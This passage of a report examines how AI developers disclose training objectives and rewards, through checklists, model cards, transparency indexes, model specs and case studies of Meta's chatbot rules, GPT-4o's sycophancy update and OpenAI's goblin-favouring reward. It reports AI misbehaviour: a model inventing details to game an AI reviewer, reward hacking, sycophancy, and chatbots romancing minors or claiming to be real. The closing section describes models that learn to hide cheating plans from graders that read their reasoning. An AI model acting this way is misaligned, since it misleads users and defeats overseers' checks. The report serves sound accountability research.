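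Goldberg and colleagues then tested what could happen if a conference used the assistant to screen submissions. They told a second model, GPT-4o, to rewrite the justifications to get better scores without changing the paper. It had three attempts per paper, received the assistant's feedback after each and kept the version with the highest score. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. In some cases the model invented a hardware description or a web address for the code, and the assistant gave these answers full marks.

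Newer models would probably misread fewer papers. They could also follow links to see whether the code exists, and compare the reward function described in the paper with the one in the code. But a model that has only the submitted files cannot establish that the authors ran that code to get their results.

### Proof that a run took place

Keita and Homan argue in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) that no checklist can solve the problem of fabricated results. Someone who has invented a table of results can tick "yes" for every item, and reviewers have no time to repeat the experiments. Sharing code is not enough either, because authors could submit a working program and report numbers from a different run.

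They propose that conferences require a record that ties the reported numbers to a particular computation and that authors cannot alter or deny afterwards. Their own tool, K-Veritas, works as follows:

1. The author adds a short command in front of the one that starts training.
2. The tool records the program's output and the activity of the processors. It also computes a hash of each source file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file.
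3. It combines everything into one hash and sends only this to an outside service, which signs it with a key that the author does not have.
4. Anyone can check the signature later. Changing a single character of the record makes the check fail.

In RL, if the authors also publish their code, this would let readers check that the published reward function is the one in the program that ran, which written disclosure alone does not allow. The record also counts every run made under the tool, including failed ones, so it would give some idea of how much trial and error preceded the result. Authors could still experiment outside the tool, and someone who controls the computer's operating system could feed it false readings. Keita and Homan accept these limits and argue that faking a result would at least take much more than a text editor. They built the tool, so they have an interest in the proposal's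 success.

Most flawed objectives do not involve fabrication. The driving researchers reported their reward formulas honestly, and anyone who added up the returns could see the faults. A signed record would have certified that the car trained on a reward that favoured crashing. Keita and Homan concede more generally that a verified experiment may still be badly designed.

Self-reporting works better when readers can check the answer in the paper. If authors claim that page 6 gives the discount factor, any reader can turn to page 6, and a false answer in a published checklist could embarrass them, although EMNLP's experience suggests that this threat is weak when nobody routinely checks. Readers can't tell from the paper alone whether the program followed the printed formula, and a signed record would be far better evidence of that than a ticked box.

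### Registering the plan in advance

Some machine learning researchers have tried preregistration, in which reviewers assess a plan before the experiments produce results. Acceptance depends on the design rather than the results, which removes one reason to search for flattering ones. NeurIPS hosted a workshop on preregistration in 2020, and other researchers have proposed versions for predictive modelling. In RL, a registered plan could specify the reward function and the true performance measure before training, and readers could compare both with those reported in the paper.

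Preregistration has not become a standard requirement. None of the 16 NeurIPS checklist questions asks for a dated plan, and in 2026 Keita and Homan still describe preregistration as something that workshops have piloted. This may be partly because RL researchers usually arrive at a reward function by trial and error, so the first training run could make a registered one obsolete.

A registration date is weaker evidence that a plan preceded the experiment in reinforcement learning than it is in medicine. Enrolling patients involves hospitals, consent forms and many witnesses, whereas a researcher can train an agent privately and register the plan afterwards. Combining registration with signed records of runs would make this harder, though not impossible. The true performance measure is easier to register than the reward, because researchers can keep the measure fixed while they revise the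 reward to improve performance on it.

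## Model cards, Reward Reports and published behaviour rules

Conference checklists apply only to papers, and companies release many models without submitting a paper for review. They usually publish a model card instead, which describes the model's purpose, performance and limits. Some also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anyone can read these documents, often from the day of release, but they rarely contain enough detail to reconstruct what the model was rewarded for during training.

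### Model cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. Their template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as groups of people for whom performance may differ), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. None is devoted to the training objective. A developer could describe a reward function under model details, which covers the training algorithm and its parameters, but the template has no specific item for one.

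The omission did little harm for the kind of model Mitchell and colleagues had in mind, such as a program that detects smiles in photographs. Such a program is trained to match the labels in its data, so a reader who knows the data knows most of the objective. But in RL, two systems can train in the same environment under different reward functions and learn opposite behaviour.

In 2024, Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Developers had filled in the training section more often than any other, but such a section can cover data and hardware without mentioning the objective. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang examined a newer sample of 100 cards from the same site for *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025). More than 90% described the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics, but only about 65% mentioned safety evaluation.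 The cards used 947 different section names, including 38 for training alone, which makes specific information harder to find.

Mamirov and colleagues also drew up a scorecard, based partly on the documentation requirements in the EU's AI Act. Its table lists 36 items (the text mentions 23) worth 100 points. Training data is worth up to 7 points, and a description of how the developer processed it is worth up to 6. No item covers rewards or graders, so a developer could score 100 without mentioning either.

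A program applies the scorecard by searching the web for evidence on each item, and three language models vote on whether the information is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3, but the program doesn't check whether the statements it finds are true. The 50 models lost the most points on reporting of deception tests, 148 out of a possible 200. These tests could reveal a bad objective through its effects, even if the developer never published the objective.

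### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

One widely used scoring system does cover training objectives. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, scores large AI developers on 100 indicators worth one point each. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies an average of 40.69 points, down from 58 the year before. The test had become harder, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged, but companies had also become less cooperative. Seven of the 23 companies the team contacted submitted a report, compared with 14 of 19 in 2024.

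To earn the point for "model objectives", a company must clearly describe the learning objective of each training stage it discloses, or clearly characterise "the nature of this update to the model". The second option is easy to meet, since on a generous reading a company could do so by stating that it used RLHF to make the model more helpful. Even so, only about half the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions.

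Anthropic was not one of them. It earned at most three of the 34 points for how it built its model, Claude 4. Its 25% score on the 12 data acquisition indicators accounts for all three, so it earned none for training stages, objectives or code.

Other indicators cover further parts of an RLHF specification, such as the instructions given to people who produce training data. Seven companies listed the abilities they had optimised for in post-training, the stages that follow a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. These lists show what a company wanted to improve but not how it scored improvement. If a contract forbids disclosure, Wan and colleagues generally award the point anyway, as long as the company is clear about the contract. Data suppliers often insist on secrecy, so a developer could earn the point for rater instructions without publishing them.

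Companies can disclose how they build their models despite commercial pressure. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing how it built its model and was the only company to release code that others could use to train it. But a high overall transparency score is a poor guide to whether readers can see the objective. xAI scored about 80% on the scorecard in *AI Transparency Atlas*, yet tied for last place in the index with 14 points. The two projects assessed different sets of models, and the index gives much more credit than the scorecard for information about how a company built its model.

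### System cards

Leading laboratories now publish system cards, which are much longer than the original model cards and report tests of a model together with its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, opens with a summary of tests covering weapons, cyberattacks, AI research ability, harmful requests and the model's behaviour as an agent. In the agent tests, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, but it refused malicious requests least often.

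The results are consistent with training that rewarded helpfulness too heavily, a grader that failed to recognise malicious requests, or a sound reward with too few examples. A reader would need the graders, their weights and the training prompts to tell these explanations apart.

System cards usually have a section on training. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 named RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among the training methods. These names identify the type of training, but two developers could use both methods and reward very different answers. Mowshowitz (2026) regularly reviews these cards, concentrating on what is new, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* discusses the training section of a later Anthropic card under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary".

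The cards are more informative about the consequences of a bad reward. Mamirov and colleagues note that Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 included investigations of reward hacking. Readers can learn from such tests that a model exploits its graders, even when they can't see the graders. But they get this information only at release, after the company has decided the results are acceptable.

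### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document specifically about what a system optimises. It gives three reasons why successive model cards would not be enough. First, a deployed system changes the world around it, for example when drivers respond to a routing app and create new traffic jams. Second, model cards don't record why the designers chose a learning method or what evidence would prove them wrong. Third, a company can replace the model behind an unchanged interface without users noticing.

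The template has six sections.

| Section | What the designers record | What a reader could learn about the objective |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and the dates on which a reward function was in use | Which reward applied at a given time |
| Optimisation intent | The goal in words, the metrics inside and outside the reward, and known cases of reward hacking | How the reward differs from what the designers want |
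| Institutional interface | Who has a stake in the system, and how people can contest its decisions | Whose interests the reward might leave out |
| Implementation | How they built the reward, scaled its terms and measured its inputs | Much of the reward function and environment |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after deployment, if possible under alternative specifications | How much behaviour depends on the designers' choices |
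| System maintenance | When they will review the report, what would trigger an early review, and a changelog | When and why the objective changed |

Several of these entries would have helped readers of the driving papers. In CARLA, the weight on damage was so small that wrecking the car barely lowered the reward. To fill in a Reward Report, the designers would have had to explain how they scaled the terms of the reward, and they might have noticed the problem. They would also have had to list metrics they used to tune the system but left out of the reward, which would have shown readers some of the trial and error behind it.

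The template covers the planning horizon (how far ahead the system looks) but does not explicitly require the discount factor, termination conditions or time step. Many of its questions are open-ended, so a designer could describe how the team engineered the reward in general terms without giving the formula. The changelog resembles the version history of a trial registration, but the designers keep it themselves, and nobody outside the company confirms that each entry is accurate or on time.

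The main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that Meta released in August 2022. Users could mark its replies as inappropriate or otherwise bad, and Meta planned to use this feedback in later versions. Meta had published the underlying language model and its model cards. Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers to turn this material into a Reward Report.

Their summary highlights questions the report raises: which metrics Meta used to judge performance, how often it would retrain the model, which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who had a veto. The question about metrics bears most directly on the objective. They mention conversation length and the ratio of negative to positive feedback as possible metrics. A chatbot that is rewarded more for longer conversations could learn to drag them out, and a reader could predict this from the metric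 alone. Gilbert and colleagues had the designers' help, so the example doesn't show that outsiders could write such a report from public documents.

They also wrote reports for a game-playing program, a film recommendation system and a traffic control project, and set up a public repository that others could contribute to. There is little sign that developers adopted the format. A 2025 list by Mamirov and colleagues of documentation formats competing for developers' attention includes model cards, datasheets, system cards and emerging regulations, but not Reward Reports. None of the 100 indicators in the transparency index requires one either. Mamirov and colleagues attribute poor documentation in general to the staff time it takes, the lack of enforcement, and the risk that details of training could help competitors. These reasons probably apply to Reward Reports too, which would also need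 updating for as long as the system was in use.

### Rules for how models should behave

Companies have been more willing to publish descriptions of the behaviour they want. In the 2025 transparency index, they earned an average of 67% of the points for behaviour policies but 15% for the properties of their training data. Anthropic earned every point for its behaviour policy and none for training objectives. Some companies keep their behaviour rules private, as Meta did with its guidelines for chatbots. But *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish such rules, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

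OpenAI published its version, the Model Spec, in 2024. It ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority, and separates hard rules from defaults that users or developers can change. It also pairs sample answers to the same prompt, one that follows the rules and one that breaks them. For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification.

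On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes the Spec as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in practice, but noticed that the rule on controlling the side effects of actions had moved from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. Because OpenAI publishes dated versions, outsiders can detect a change in its intentions, much as they can detect a change in a trial's registered outcomes.

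A change in the reward could still go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and explains that it leaves out details such as the exact training recipe, because these may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. The Spec is therefore closer to a true performance measure than to a reward function. It tells readers which behaviour is better, including by ranking pairs of answers, but they cannot look up how the reward scores those answers. The driving papers, by contrast, gave readers the reward but left them to judge for themselves that crashing is worse than staying parked.

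Many different rewards fit the same list of values. Suppose a grader scores two answers out of 10 for care and for honesty. Answer A gets 9 for care and 4 for honesty, and answer B gets 6 and 8. If the two scores count equally, B wins by 14 to 13. If care counts double, A wins by 22 to 20. A company could therefore list both values accurately and still train its model to prefer the less honest answer.

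The Spec does include a commitment about training. OpenAI states that it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit them. This would rule out some misaligned objectives, such as a reward for keeping people talking. But readers cannot verify that the commitment is met, and a grader could give higher scores to longer conversations even if nobody intended it.

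### How the rules enter training

OpenAI trains its models towards the Model Spec and tests them against it, but has no single method for teaching everything in it. The company mentions deliberative alignment, a technique for teaching a model to reason about written rules before it answers, and adds that this is not a complete solution. It aims to keep the Spec between zero and three months ahead of how its models behave, and gives several reasons why they fall short:

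- Training may lag behind changes to the Spec.
- Training may accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it.
- No training process can cover every situation.
- A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and behave differently elsewhere.

The second of these could result from a misaligned objective, while the last is goal misgeneralization. A user who catches a model breaking a rule can't tell which of these caused it. OpenAI's published test scenarios, Model Spec Evals, make departures easier to find, but finding the cause still requires information about training. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October the company admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version and said it was testing new training methods.

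Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), gives more detail about how the text is used in training. Claude uses the constitution to generate training material, including conversations where it is relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers.

Rankings are especially important because they can be turned into a reward. In the original version of this method, Constitutional AI, Anthropic built the reward as in RLHF, except that a model, rather than human raters, judged the pairs of answers. The written principles affected the reward only through how the judging model interpreted them and how well the reward model imitated its choices. If the judging model tended to mistake a confident tone for honesty, the reward model would learn to reward confidence, and reading the principles would not reveal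 this. Anthropic has changed its methods considerably since then, so the principles may now affect the reward differently.

Anthropic wrote the constitution for its main, generally available Claude models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. For those models, readers know less about both the intended behaviour and the reward.

### Published rewards

A few developers have published the reward itself. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed account in *Nature* that September. For mathematics and programming, the reward is the sum of two scores. One is for accuracy, judged by a known answer or by tests of the program, and the other is for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Because the model tended to mix languages, DeepSeek later added a third term, the share of words in its reasoning that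 were in the intended language.

With this much information, an outsider can apply the same kind of check that exposed flaws in the driving rewards. Suppose a correct answer and a correct format earn 1 point each. A correct answer with reasoning entirely in the wrong language earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 points. A wrong answer with reasoning entirely in the right language also earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 points, although most people who want a mathematical problem solved would prefer the correct answer. Such extreme cases may be too rare to affect training, and DeepSeek reported that the language term slightly reduced performance, but readers can still see the trade-off and argue about it.

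For general requests, DeepSeek used reward models to score helpfulness and safety. The paper explains how the researchers built these models, but readers cannot calculate a score from the description. DeepSeek used these scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while the model's results on programming problems got worse. DeepSeek's researchers noticed this by comparing the reward with a separate measure of performance, but outsiders could not read the detailed account until eight months after the model's release.

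*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which helps run the index, gives DeepSeek a score of 32 out of 100. The index team did most of its scoring before the *Nature* paper appeared, but the low score also reflects gaps in disclosure. DeepSeek met only one of the five indicators on the properties of training data, the one on size. Outsiders can therefore examine the formula but not the full set of problems to which it applied.

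The index covers only companies, so it leaves out the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that has disclosed more. In November 2025, Ai2 released the Olmo 3 family of language models along with their training data, code and intermediate versions. The RL code includes the graders. Programs check mathematical answers, run tests on computer code and verify that a response follows instructions such as a word limit, while another language model judges open-ended conversation. Outsiders can run these graders on answers they choose. For example, they can test whether the judge rates a polite but false answer above a blunt but correct one, instead of inferring this from the finished model's behaviour.

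## Three flawed objectives at AI companies and how they came to light

Anyone can test Ai2's graders, but most developers keep theirs private. The public usually learns what a company rewarded its model for only when something goes wrong and the company explains it, or when a document leaks. Three incidents at Meta and OpenAI are well enough documented to date the main events and to consider which disclosure, and to whom, might have exposed the problem sooner. Any answer is a judgement, because nobody can rerun the incidents under different rules.

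### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed the contents of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, which ran to more than 200 pages, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviour when building and training Meta's AI products. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints both stories that Horwitz published on 14 August. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

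The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and gave sample lines. The chatbot could also praise a child's looks, but not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other rules allowed false medical information, such as a claim that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, on the grounds that no Meta policy required information to be accurate.

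When Reuters sent questions, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. A spokesman called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta kept the rules that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults, and declined to share the updated document.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Meta's head of child safety policy objects to letting adults create romantic chatbots that play minors |
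| Early 2024 | Meta releases its companion chatbots |
| March 2024 | Employees write that colleagues are working on romance chatbots for under-18s and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, has rejected parental controls |
| April 2025 | *The Wall Street Journal* reports that the chatbots engage in sexual role play with users of all ages |
| Early August 2025 | Reuters asks about the document, and Meta removes the passages on children |
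| 14 August 2025 | Reuters publishes its stories |
| January 2026 | Meta announces that it has removed teenagers' access to AI companions until a new version is ready |

The 2024 messages became public through a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. By August 2026, the state had won $942 million over a wider range of harms to children, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. In one message, an employee relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, according to a Reuters report carried by DZRH News, *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

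The date the permission entered the rules is still not public. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, US senator Hawley (2025) gave Meta until 19 September to produce every draft and final version of the policies, and asked who had approved them and how long they had been in effect.

The document governed the work of people who trained the chatbots, but the public record does not show how their work affected the reward. Meta hires contractors to review users' conversations with its chatbots to improve the chatbots, and Smith (2025) describes interviews that four of these contractors gave to Business Insider. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, contractors later reportedly trained the chatbots with revised guidelines, which bar romantic role play with minors. If contractors rated or compared answers under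 the original standards, those standards were in effect the rater instructions of an RLHF system. Meta could also have used the standards to write example answers or set up filters.

The standards described permitted answers, which were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" and which training would not necessarily reward. But suppose raters can reject an answer only for breaking a rule, and both a friendly and a flirtatious answer to a teenager pass. Some other part of the reward then decides between them. If the reward includes users' willingness to keep talking, training may favour flirtation. Current and former employees told Reuters that the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement with its chatbots, but there is no public evidence that Meta's reward measured engagement.

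Anyone who read the passage on children could see what was wrong with it, without calculating returns or knowing anything about RL. Omissions are harder to notice because the reader has to think of the missing rule. Reuters found nothing in the document that restricted chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairments, died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly assured him it was real.

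Meta would very probably have removed the passages on children earlier if it had published the document. The *Journal* had reported on the chatbots' behaviour in April, but Meta kept the passages until August, when a reporter's questions about the text led it to remove them. Markey, another US senator, complained that Meta had used the guidelines internally without revising them until the Reuters report. Showing the document to more people inside Meta might have achieved little, since its child safety staff had already objected to similar features without success.

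If the permission was in force when the chatbots launched, publishing it then could have led to its removal up to a year and a half sooner. However, a company that knows it must publish its rules may leave such permissions unwritten or put them in a private document. The software developer Willison (2025) found Meta's secrecy understandable, but wanted more openness because documents like this are some of the best available guides to how a chatbot will behave.

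### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company's Model Spec, which was already public, discouraged flattery. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. (Researchers usually call this kind of flattery and excessive agreement *sycophancy*.) In the RL stage, several reward signals, each with its own weight, score every answer on criteria such as whether it is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it.

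The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 3 points above a flattering one. One change shifts the scores 2 points towards flattery, and another shifts them 1.5 points. If engineers test each change alone, the frank answer still wins, by 1 point with the first change and 1.5 with the second. If they combine the changes and the effects add up, the flattering answer wins by half a point. OpenAI has not published the real weights or scores, so outsiders can't check how close the scores were before the update.

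OpenAI's checks before launch gave mixed results:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. None of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, users seemed to like the model.
- Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not specifically report sycophancy.

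OpenAI decided that the testers' impressions did not outweigh the positive results from A/B tests with users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because they measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, both the training reward and the test result go up. OpenAI needed a separate measure of what it wanted, such as a test of whether the model tells users when they are wrong.

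The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI published the fuller account, which covered the added reward signal and the testers' doubts, on 2 May.

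Signs of trouble had appeared earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them. The April update cannot have caused those conversations, because they took place before it. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

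OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. The company had expected the April update to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance and gave too little information in the release notes. It promised to announce even small updates in future and to explain their known limitations. It did not promise to publish its reward signals or their weights.

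A list of the reward signals would have given a well-informed reader reason to worry. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed human preference data that Anthropic had used to train models to be helpful. All else being equal, the data somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, and this agreement was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also helped. Any single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6%.

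However, the list would not have proved that the reward favoured flattery. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) tested Starling-LM, a model trained with RLHF, on feedback about poems. When users liked a poem, the model's feedback became more positive 70% of the time, compared with 7% when they disliked it. The RL stage had increased this sycophancy only slightly, and the reward model did not seem to favour it, even though the behaviour looks like the result of a reward for pleasing people. To find out what GPT-4o's reward favoured, a reviewer would have had to score pairs of frank and flattering answers with the full set of signals and weights.

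OpenAI completed the rollback five days after launch, so publishing the list of signals on launch day could have brought it forward by five days at most. Disclosing the list before launch could have done more. OpenAI's staff had the list and knew about the risk, yet did not run a sycophancy test. An outside reviewer with the same information and no stake in the launch might well have asked for the results of such a test and learned that there were none. Whether this would have stopped the release depends on whether the reviewer had the power to delay it. The reviewer would probably have found the testers' doubts at least as useful as the list.

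### The "Nerdy" reward

The last incident was almost harmless, but its cause was much harder to find. In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. While training the model to adopt this personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors that mentioned creatures.

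| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| Later in November | A check of the model's verbal habits finds that "goblin" has risen by 175% in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52% |
| March 2026 | After the launch of GPT-5.4, with creature words rising further, OpenAI retires the Nerdy personality |
| Before 29 April 2026 | OpenAI identifies the reward as the cause, but GPT-5.5 is already in training |
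| 28 April 2026 | An instruction against goblins in OpenAI's published coding prompt attracts attention |
| 29 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes its explanation |

The release date of GPT-5.1 comes from VICE, and the other events come from OpenAI's account and from coverage of the coding prompt. OpenAI has not given the date it introduced the reward, and it thinks the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

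Users' complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar prompted the November check. A safety researcher had come across a few mentions of goblins and asked colleagues to include them in the check. The use of creature words had increased by a large amount, but they still seemed too rare to be alarming, and the next internal analysis came only with GPT-5.4.

In that analysis, Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere, since (66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78. This pointed to the personality but not yet to the reward, because the personality's prompt alone could have made the model whimsical.

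To examine the rewards, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from the model's RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. Suppose the model wrote four answers to one question, and the Nerdy reward gave 8 and 7 points to the two with a goblin and 6 and 5 to the two without. The goblin answers would score 2 points higher on average, a difference called the uplift. Repeating this for other tasks and for each reward signal shows which signals tend to favour the words.

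Pairing answers by task is essential because it rules out differences between tasks as an explanation. If fantasy stories usually earned high scores and also contained many goblins, goblins would correlate with high scores even if mentioning them had no effect on the reward.

The Nerdy reward stood out immediately in OpenAI's audit because it gave a positive uplift to creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unrelated to these words would do so in about half. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets, but the smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If the datasets were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, 16 or more out of 21 would be positive only about 1.3% of the time. Some signal is more likely to stand out by chance when several are compared, but the figures from ChatGPT's responses had already pointed to the same personality.

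The audit does not establish that the word itself raised the scores, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Someone with access to the reward could settle this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and rescoring the otherwise unchanged answer. The model could have learned the habit in either case, because answers with goblins received more reward.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers without it. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often creature words occurred during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The model had learned the habit under the Nerdy prompt and carried it over to other prompts.

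Training on the model's own writing probably made this worse. Developers often train a model on selected answers from an earlier one, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Once the reward had made creature words more common, some of these answers contained them, and training on those answers made the model more likely to use the words again.

This loop could also pass the habit to a new model. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the model's fine-tuning data, and later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too. Retiring the personality had reduced creature words in GPT-5.4, but they rose again in GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the words out of its training data. As a stopgap, it also instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid them.

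The Nerdy prompt would not have helped an outsider predict any of this. The portion OpenAI published calls for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and "playful use of language", but does not mention creatures. A list of reward signals might have included "encourages the Nerdy personality", which also sounds harmless. The preference for creatures was visible only in the scores the reward gave to actual answers.

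Another published prompt did expose the symptom. OpenAI had released the instructions for its Codex tool, and on 28 April Willison (2026) quoted the rule that the model should never talk about goblins or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo could not tell from the instructions why the rule existed (*‘Never Talk About Goblins’*). A Google employee then posted logs in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 repeatedly used "goblin", and a member of the Codex team confirmed that this was one of the reasons for the rule. OpenAI published its full explanation the next day. The attention may have hastened the explanation, but the company had already found and removed the faulty reward.

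Letting outsiders run the reward on answers of their choice could have revealed the flaw sooner, but only if they had thought to compare creature words or had searched automatically for any word that raised scores. OpenAI had full access to the scores and saw a clear sign of the habit in November, but didn't connect the habit to the scores until March at the earliest. An audit in November might have kept the habit out of GPT-5.5. OpenAI probably took so long because the goblins seemed unimportant, and outside researchers might have given them equally low priority.

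### What each disclosure would have exposed

The three cases differ mainly in how much access a reader would have needed to find the flaw. The entries below are judgements about what each kind of disclosure would probably have revealed.

| Disclosure | Meta's chatbot rules | GPT-4o update | "Nerdy" reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules and prompts | The permission was obvious to any reader | No sign of the flaw, since the Model Spec discouraged flattery | No sign of the flaw |
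| List of reward signals | Possibly a further warning, if engagement was among them | A reason to suspect flattery | The name of the reward, but no hint of its preference |
| Weights and results of tests before launch | Unclear, because nobody outside Meta knows what it tested | The lack of a sycophancy test, and testers' doubts | Little, because nobody would have planned a test for goblins |
| Reward scores for answers that the reader chooses | Could have shown whether training rewarded flirtation | Could have shown whether flattery beat frankness | Would have revealed the preference to anyone who tested those words |

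Written rules are the easiest disclosure to use because parents, journalists and legislators can judge them. A list of reward signals is useful mainly to readers who know how similar signals have failed. Access to scores can expose flaws that aren't written down anywhere, but somebody has to decide which answers to compare. Developers also have more reason to resist giving this access, because a competitor could use the scores to train its own model.

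Employees at both companies had relevant information well before the public did. Meta's safety staff objected in January 2024, some of OpenAI's testers had doubts before the GPT-4o launch, and OpenAI measured the rise in mentions of goblins months before it found the cause. Public disclosure would therefore have helped mainly by giving this information to people with different priorities. Those priorities made a clear difference at Meta, which had approved the passages internally but removed them after a reporter asked about them.

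These cases are also probably not typical of flawed objectives, because people could easily recognise the behaviour each one produced. Users can notice when a model mentions goblins, and many can tell when a chatbot is flattering them. A reward that made a model slightly too confident about medical or financial questions might attract no complaints, and neither the company nor outsiders would know which answers to compare.

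## Graders that read reasoning they were not meant to see

Meta and OpenAI had chosen the rules and rewards behind those three incidents, even if they misjudged some of the effects. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their graders had been receiving text that company policy was supposed to keep out of the reward. The specification in use was therefore different from the one the companies had described.

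Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought, or CoT. Developers search it for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a model has to repair a program and writes that the tests cover only three inputs, so it will store those three answers. If a grader reads this and deducts points, training would reward the model either for repairing the program properly or for cheating without writing down the plan. If the model learned to leave out the plan, reasoning that showed no sign of cheating would no longer be evidence of honest work.

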